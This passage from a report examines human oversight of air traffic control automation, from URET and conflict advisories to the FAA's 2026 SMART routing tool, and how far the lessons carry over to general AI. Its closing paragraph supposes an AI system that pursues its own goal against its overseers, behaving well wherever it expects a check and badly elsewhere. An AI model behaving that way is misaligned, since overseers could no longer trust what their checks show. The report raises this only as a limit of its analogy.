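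Another experiment is closer to the use of advisories because people could choose whether to use the automation. Students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a marker, and could leave the sorting to a system that was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. Only 35 percent used it under normal conditions and 50 percent under high workload, so under-use was at least as common as over-use. However, the proportion using the system did not fall after it failed. When the researcher repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

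Gawron also reports an analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which the most common lapse in situation awareness was failure to monitor, usually because of distraction by another task. In a separate list of 14 accidents, controllers appear in only four, three of which happened on runways. None of the listed causes is a suggestion from a controller's decision-support tool.

The second report, *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), concentrates on airline cockpits and on research from 1970 to 2000. Much of it concerns mode awareness. Two researchers counted the possible paths through the automation of four Boeing models and found that mode changes were extremely complex. The 93 pilots they surveyed, most of whom flew for airlines, found those changes troublesome. In 1992, an airliner crashed at Strasbourg after its crew set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of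 3.3 degrees, two settings that looked much alike on the display.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* uses the same crash as an example of complacency but describes it differently. In its account, the pilot flew low and slowly towards rising ground, and the automation would not let the nose come up. The two accounts are hard to reconcile and suggest different remedies. If the crew trusted the automation too much, training might help, but if two settings looked alike, the display needs to change. Readers should check the original investigations before relying on either account.

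Gawron found mixed results on workload. In a 1962 simulator study, more automation reduced the workload of two pilots, though it still peaked during transitions between mission phases. A later study found that workload at touchdown was no lower with autopilots than with manual flying. Military intelligence analysts worked no faster with automated files than with manual ones, but they were more accurate. The FAA's finding that advisories led to earlier action without reducing workload is therefore not unusual.

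The guidance consists largely of questions for designers, many of them from the 1970s. They include whether pilots keep skills they practise only occasionally, and whether they perform worse when a failure suddenly puts them back in control. Gawron extends the second concern to air traffic control, where a controller who has learned to rely on a system may have little time to notice its failure, understand the situation and recover. The argument is plausible, but the experiments behind it do not show how often controllers would fail to recover.

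### Saved work and the missing colleague

Automation can also change staffing. URET's electronic flight list spared controllers the handling of paper strips. On its visits in 2004, the San Jose State team saw fewer two-person sectors than it expected, and controllers who kept working alone as traffic grew heavier. Corker and colleagues call this a "stretched" system, in which management responds to the saved work by assigning fewer people, so those who remain may be as busy as before.

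Part of URET had helped to remove the associate, the person for whom CAASD had designed the tool's planning functions. A radar controller working alone has little time to look for better routes, and Corker and colleagues never saw one use URET to evaluate a route.

This explanation is reasonable, but the team had no staffing figures from before URET and used its own judgement to estimate what was normal. The team also reports that errors blamed on URET were more likely with one controller than with two. The statistics for that claim are unreliable, since a squared correlation printed beside it is negative, which is impossible.

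The advisories' benefit also depends on staffing. In the 2013 simulation every sector had two controllers, and giving the advisories to the associate alone brought most of the benefit. If a centre responded by leaving the associate's seat empty, nobody would be there to use them. The advisories could be shown on the radar display instead, but participants said the radar controller had difficulty using them in busy traffic.

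### Clearances that pilots never received

The San Jose State team noticed a more immediate danger in a shortcut on the radar display. A controller could select an aircraft, scroll to a new altitude, speed or heading, and close the menu, and the centre's main computer would record the change. The screen then looked as though the job was done, but the computer had no link to the aircraft, so the controller still had to give the instruction by radio. Three times in about 48 hours of observation, a controller entered a clearance and did not tell the pilot.

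A controller might enter a descent from 35,000 to 31,000 feet into the computer, then be distracted by a call from another aircraft before telling the pilot to descend. The conflict probe may then check the wrong path, because the computer has the airliner descending while it is still flying level at 35,000 feet. The entry was hard to see from the associate's position, so the associate could not easily catch the slip, and many sectors had no associate.

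Forgetting to give the pilot an instruction is a lapse of memory, but the design turned it into a failure of mode awareness. The display made an instruction that had only been recorded in the computer look as if the pilot had received it. As with the descent settings at Strasbourg, asking people to be more careful would leave the misleading display in place. Corker and colleagues considered the error very likely to recur, but their three cases are too few for a reliable rate. They do not report what happened to the aircraft.

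Data links remove the gap for aircraft that have them, since the controller's entry can itself send the clearance. They can also cause new confusion while only some aircraft are equipped. In the 2013 simulation, similar menu selections sent a message to some aircraft but left the controller to speak to the others. The advisory menus showed which method applied, and controllers rated the reminders of steps not yet issued among the most helpful features, at 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5. Hah and colleagues did not report whether any clearances still went unspoken.

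## Human oversight of machine learning tools in air traffic control

In autumn 2026 the FAA began using an AI-based tool to plan traffic called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), built by a private company, Air Space Intelligence. Officials defend its use by saying that people still make the decisions. URET and the Conflict Resolution Advisories also left decisions to people, so the research on them can help test this defence.

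### What SMART does

BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) describes the 12-year contract for two systems that the FAA awarded in June. The first is a data system that the FAA calls the new technological backbone of its national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The second, SMART, is the AI layer within that data system and turns the data into recommendations about routes and schedules.

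SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity. If storms were moving towards the airspace west of Washington, SMART might recommend sending some arrivals around the southern end of the storms before the nearby sectors fill up. Controllers would still have to keep those aircraft apart. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) quotes the FAA as saying that the tool will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Other descriptions mention only congestion, so by "conflicts" the FAA probably means too many flights competing for the same airspace, not the pairs of converging aircraft that trigger URET's alerts.

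In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre, which forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, attributes that final decision to local controllers instead, as does BigGo Finance. The difference matters for oversight because, if managers decide, a controller may first encounter a bad reroute as extra traffic at the edge of her sector, when she can object only by refusing the handoff.

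The FAA started using SMART on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November it announced that it would use the tool in the airspace of all 22 en route centres. By the agency's count, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and on average each had saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of more than 45,000 nationally. Like the early figures for URET, these figures measure savings and do not show how many recommendations people refused or how many turned out badly.

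### The dispute over its introduction

A week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace". He said that the AI would give controllers information and would not be "the most complicated AI" (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). The FAA also promised that its staff would review every recommendation and that SMART could not replace controllers or take control of an aircraft (Belmore, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, 2026).

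The controllers' union says that the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had been told that controllers received no training on the tool before its launch. He wanted the FAA to suspend it until controllers' feedback and independent stress tests had shown it to be safe. A conversation with the FAA's administrator eased some of these worries, as Graham reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026), but in October Beyer still joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause. In a letter quoted by Reuters in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026), they complained that "we have not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports".

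The lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA's November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). The announcement came 50 days after the launch, so if the evaluation began at launch, the FAA expanded the tool before the evaluation was over. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout.

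The chief executives of four large carriers praised SMART in the FAA's launch announcement, but airlines had warned that an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations.

The critics object that the FAA has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge the tool. That is a fair complaint about a safety claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. The critics do not cite a harmful recommendation in any of these objections.

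### Four conditions for safe advice

The FAA's defence relies on the common argument that the tool only advises and a person decides, so a bad recommendation does no harm unless that person accepts it. This makes the tool safe only if four things are true.

1. The person notices when a recommendation is bad.
2. The person has enough time and information to judge it.
3. Habit does not lead the person to accept or ignore recommendations without judging them.
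4. The person can still do the job without the tool.

Controllers in the FAA's 2013 simulation noticed bad advice when it broke a familiar rule, such as an altitude meant for traffic going the other way. But a bad reroute may not break any rule. If SMART recommends sending flights south of a storm and the storm then turns south, the recommendation may have looked sensible to everyone who approved it. Nobody could have confirmed the forecast was wrong until the weather changed. Reroutes that are each reasonable can also be bad as a group, for instance if they all lead through a sector where a trainee is working.

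SMART's several reviewers make it more likely that someone notices a bad recommendation, but perhaps by less than their number suggests. If each of three reviewers misses one bad recommendation in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all look at the same forecast, whatever misleads one may mislead the others, and in the worst case one in ten still gets through. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the others are checking. The local manager's review helps most when she knows something that the specialists in Washington do not.

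The condition about time is easier to meet for SMART than for URET, since SMART is meant to act before congestion builds. The condition about information is harder to meet. A controller can check a conflict alert by looking at two aircraft, but a manager cannot look through 200 streams of data and needs to know which ones led to the recommendation. Even with URET, alerts were harder to check when the flight list left out the second aircraft.

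Habit has led people both to underuse automation and to rely on it too much. Controllers followed up few of URET's alerts, while some pilots in an experiment that Gawron reviewed kept using automation that was failing. Both groups were free to decide otherwise, so giving people the final say does not ensure that they will exercise it.

The FAA could look for such habits by recording how often managers reject SMART's recommendations. But a low rate could mean either that the advice is good or that managers approve it without much thought. The FAA could distinguish the two by planting bad recommendations in a simulation.

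SMART probably meets the last condition at present, because traffic managers planned without it until this autumn. That could change if managers lose practice or the FAA assigns fewer people. Beyer objected to using AI "as a substitute for rebuilding the human-directed air traffic controller workforce", and Corker and colleagues thought staffing had been reduced because URET saved work. But the FAA currently reports about 11,000 controllers in its towers, the most in a decade, and a record 4,000 people brought into its hiring pipeline. A manager can quickly reject a reroute, but the command centre may find it harder to work without the data system underneath SMART, which supports its operations.

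The four conditions are also likely to fail together. On a stormy afternoon, forecasts are less certain, more flights need rerouting and managers have less time for each. A manager who refuses a recommendation must find an alternative when she is busiest. URET's alerts similarly got worse in heavy traffic. An average over many quiet days would hide such failures, so an evaluation of SMART should report results from the worst days separately.

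### The reply from controllers' experience

Defenders of advisory tools can answer that these conditions are too strict, because licensed controllers already work safely with imperfect tools without examining every output with equal care. Studies of UK controllers in 2025 and 2026 support this reply, finding that controllers learn where a tool is weak and cross-check it there.

American evidence fits this account. Supervisors who knew what the NAS Monitor left out also looked at the radar scopes, and frequent false Conflict Alerts did not slow controllers' responses to true ones. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of safety. A tool that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, all of them near thunderstorms, may be safer for experienced controllers to use than one that is wrong in 2 percent of cases with no visible pattern.

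This is the best reply available to the FAA, but it applies only where people can learn a tool's weaknesses. To do that, they need recognisable patterns in the tool's errors, another source to check it against, and regular feedback on how its predictions turned out.

Traffic managers who use SMART may get little feedback on their decisions. A controller who ignores a URET alert sees within minutes whether the two aircraft came close, but a manager who accepts a reroute never sees how long the flight would have taken on its old route or whether the predicted congestion would have formed. Rozen faced the same difficulty in measuring URET's accuracy. Managers can learn more from the recommendations they refuse, because the traffic then develops without the change. The FAA could also run SMART on recorded traffic and compare its forecasts with what happened.

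Controllers and managers also need time to gain experience with a tool. Beyer was told that the controllers received no training before the launch. If so, and if the managers received none either, both groups had to start learning the tool's weaknesses on live traffic. Training could shorten that period by covering where the tool did badly in the developer's own tests.

### When a tool's weak points change

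The same skill probably does not carry over fully to systems that learn from data. This is an inference from studies of older tools, and none of those studies tested it.

The NAS Monitor leaves out one kind of flight, so its blind spot is easy to describe. Controllers could also explain many of URET's false alerts, because they knew which turns they had not typed in. A learned system, however, may fail only when several conditions coincide, such as a certain wind, an unusual mix of aircraft and a closed runway. Each manager might see that combination once a year and have no reason to connect the cases.

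An update can also change where a tool fails. In an invented example, a tool gives bad advice in 5 of 100 cases. Four of the five arise in a situation that an experienced manager knows to check, so she catches those four and misses one. After the developer retrains the tool, it gives bad advice in 3 of 100 cases, but only one of them arises in the familiar situation, so she catches that one and misses two. The tool is more accurate, but twice as many errors get past her because her knowledge of it is out of date.

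The example oversimplifies by assuming that she catches every error she looks for and no others. Ordinary software changes too, and controllers had to adapt when the FAA replaced the URET prototype with a production version. A developer can also test a learned system on years of recorded traffic and may find weaknesses that no single manager would discover, but the people who oversee the tool benefit only if they hear about those weaknesses. It would help to keep one version in use long enough to learn it, to repeat the tests after each update, and to tell managers where errors have become more common and where they have become rarer.

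It is uncertain how far this applies to SMART, because the FAA's description of its engine as "AI-supported" doesn't make clear how much of the tool is learned from data or how often it changes.

### Guidance from MITRE and speech recognition from CAASD

MITRE's 2018 guide to human-machine teaming, which is part of the company's wider work rather than CAASD's specifically, treats several of these problems as design problems. Its theme of observability is relevant to whether a manager has the information to judge a recommendation. An observable SMART display might name the storm and the crowded sector behind a reroute. Directability would let the manager correct the tool instead of only accepting or refusing its recommendation. She could, for instance, tell it to keep traffic out of a sector where a trainee is working. The guide addresses habit through calibrated trust, which is harder to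 achieve if the tool's performance changes with each update.

MITRE's wider work also includes a list of questions for AI trust engineering. Such questions can expose a missing safeguard before a tool enters service, but written answers are weaker evidence than a trial with controllers. Design guidance also has little influence on staffing, and a well-designed display does not help if a centre later removes the person who was supposed to look at it.

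CAASD's machine learning work includes speech recognition for radio communication between controllers and pilots. Such software has to transcribe the speech and then extract the parts of each instruction. For example, from a call sign followed by "descend and maintain flight level three one zero", it should identify the aircraft, the descent and the altitude of 31,000 feet.

This could help with two problems that the San Jose State team found in 2004. Software could compare what a controller typed with what she said, and warn her when she had entered a clearance but not spoken it. It could also send the conflict probe any turns that a busy controller had given by radio but not typed in, which would reduce the resulting false alerts. The evidence on URET shows only that these problems exist, not that software would solve them.

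Speech recognition would introduce its own errors. If the software confused two similar call signs, it might give the probe a descent for the wrong aircraft. Unless the controller noticed the error in an entry she had not made, the probe would check a path that no aircraft was flying. Asking her to confirm every transcription would prevent this but would bring back the typing. Using speech recognition to warn of a possible unspoken clearance is safer, because a mistaken warning distracts her only briefly and leaves the flight data unchanged.

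### Limits of the comparison with general AI

The connection between CAASD's research and the governance of general AI systems is an analogy rather than a documented influence. In describing the FAA's plans, Duffy said that the tools under consideration differed from the advanced general-purpose models that have raised wider safety concerns.

A conflict probe has a narrow task, and researchers can count its false and missed alerts because it is clear whether two aircraft have lost separation. A general AI system may write both legal summaries and computer programs, and reviewers may disagree about whether either is good. Its weaknesses are much harder to find because its tasks keep changing.

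Controllers are licensed, work under detailed rules and are personally accountable for a loss of separation. Many users of general AI have no training in checking it and may use it because they could not do the task themselves. In this respect, evidence from control rooms probably overstates how well people oversee general AI. If trained specialists often ignore alerts or miss an automated system's failures, untrained users are unlikely to do better.

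Comparing controllers with people who oversee AI can be misleading because controllers may have less time to act or more. A controller has only minutes to act on a URET alert, while someone reviewing an AI-written report can often leave it until the next day. But an AI agent that carries out many steps on a computer may finish before anyone has looked at the first one, and in that case oversight has to depend on limits set beforehand.

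The largest difference is that URET and the advisories do not pursue goals of their own, and their errors do not adapt to a controller's checks. Her experience is useful because a blind spot she found last month will still be there today unless someone changes the software. A system that pursued a goal against its overseers' wishes could behave well wherever it expected a check and badly elsewhere. Research on controllers and their tools offers no evidence about how well people would oversee such a system.
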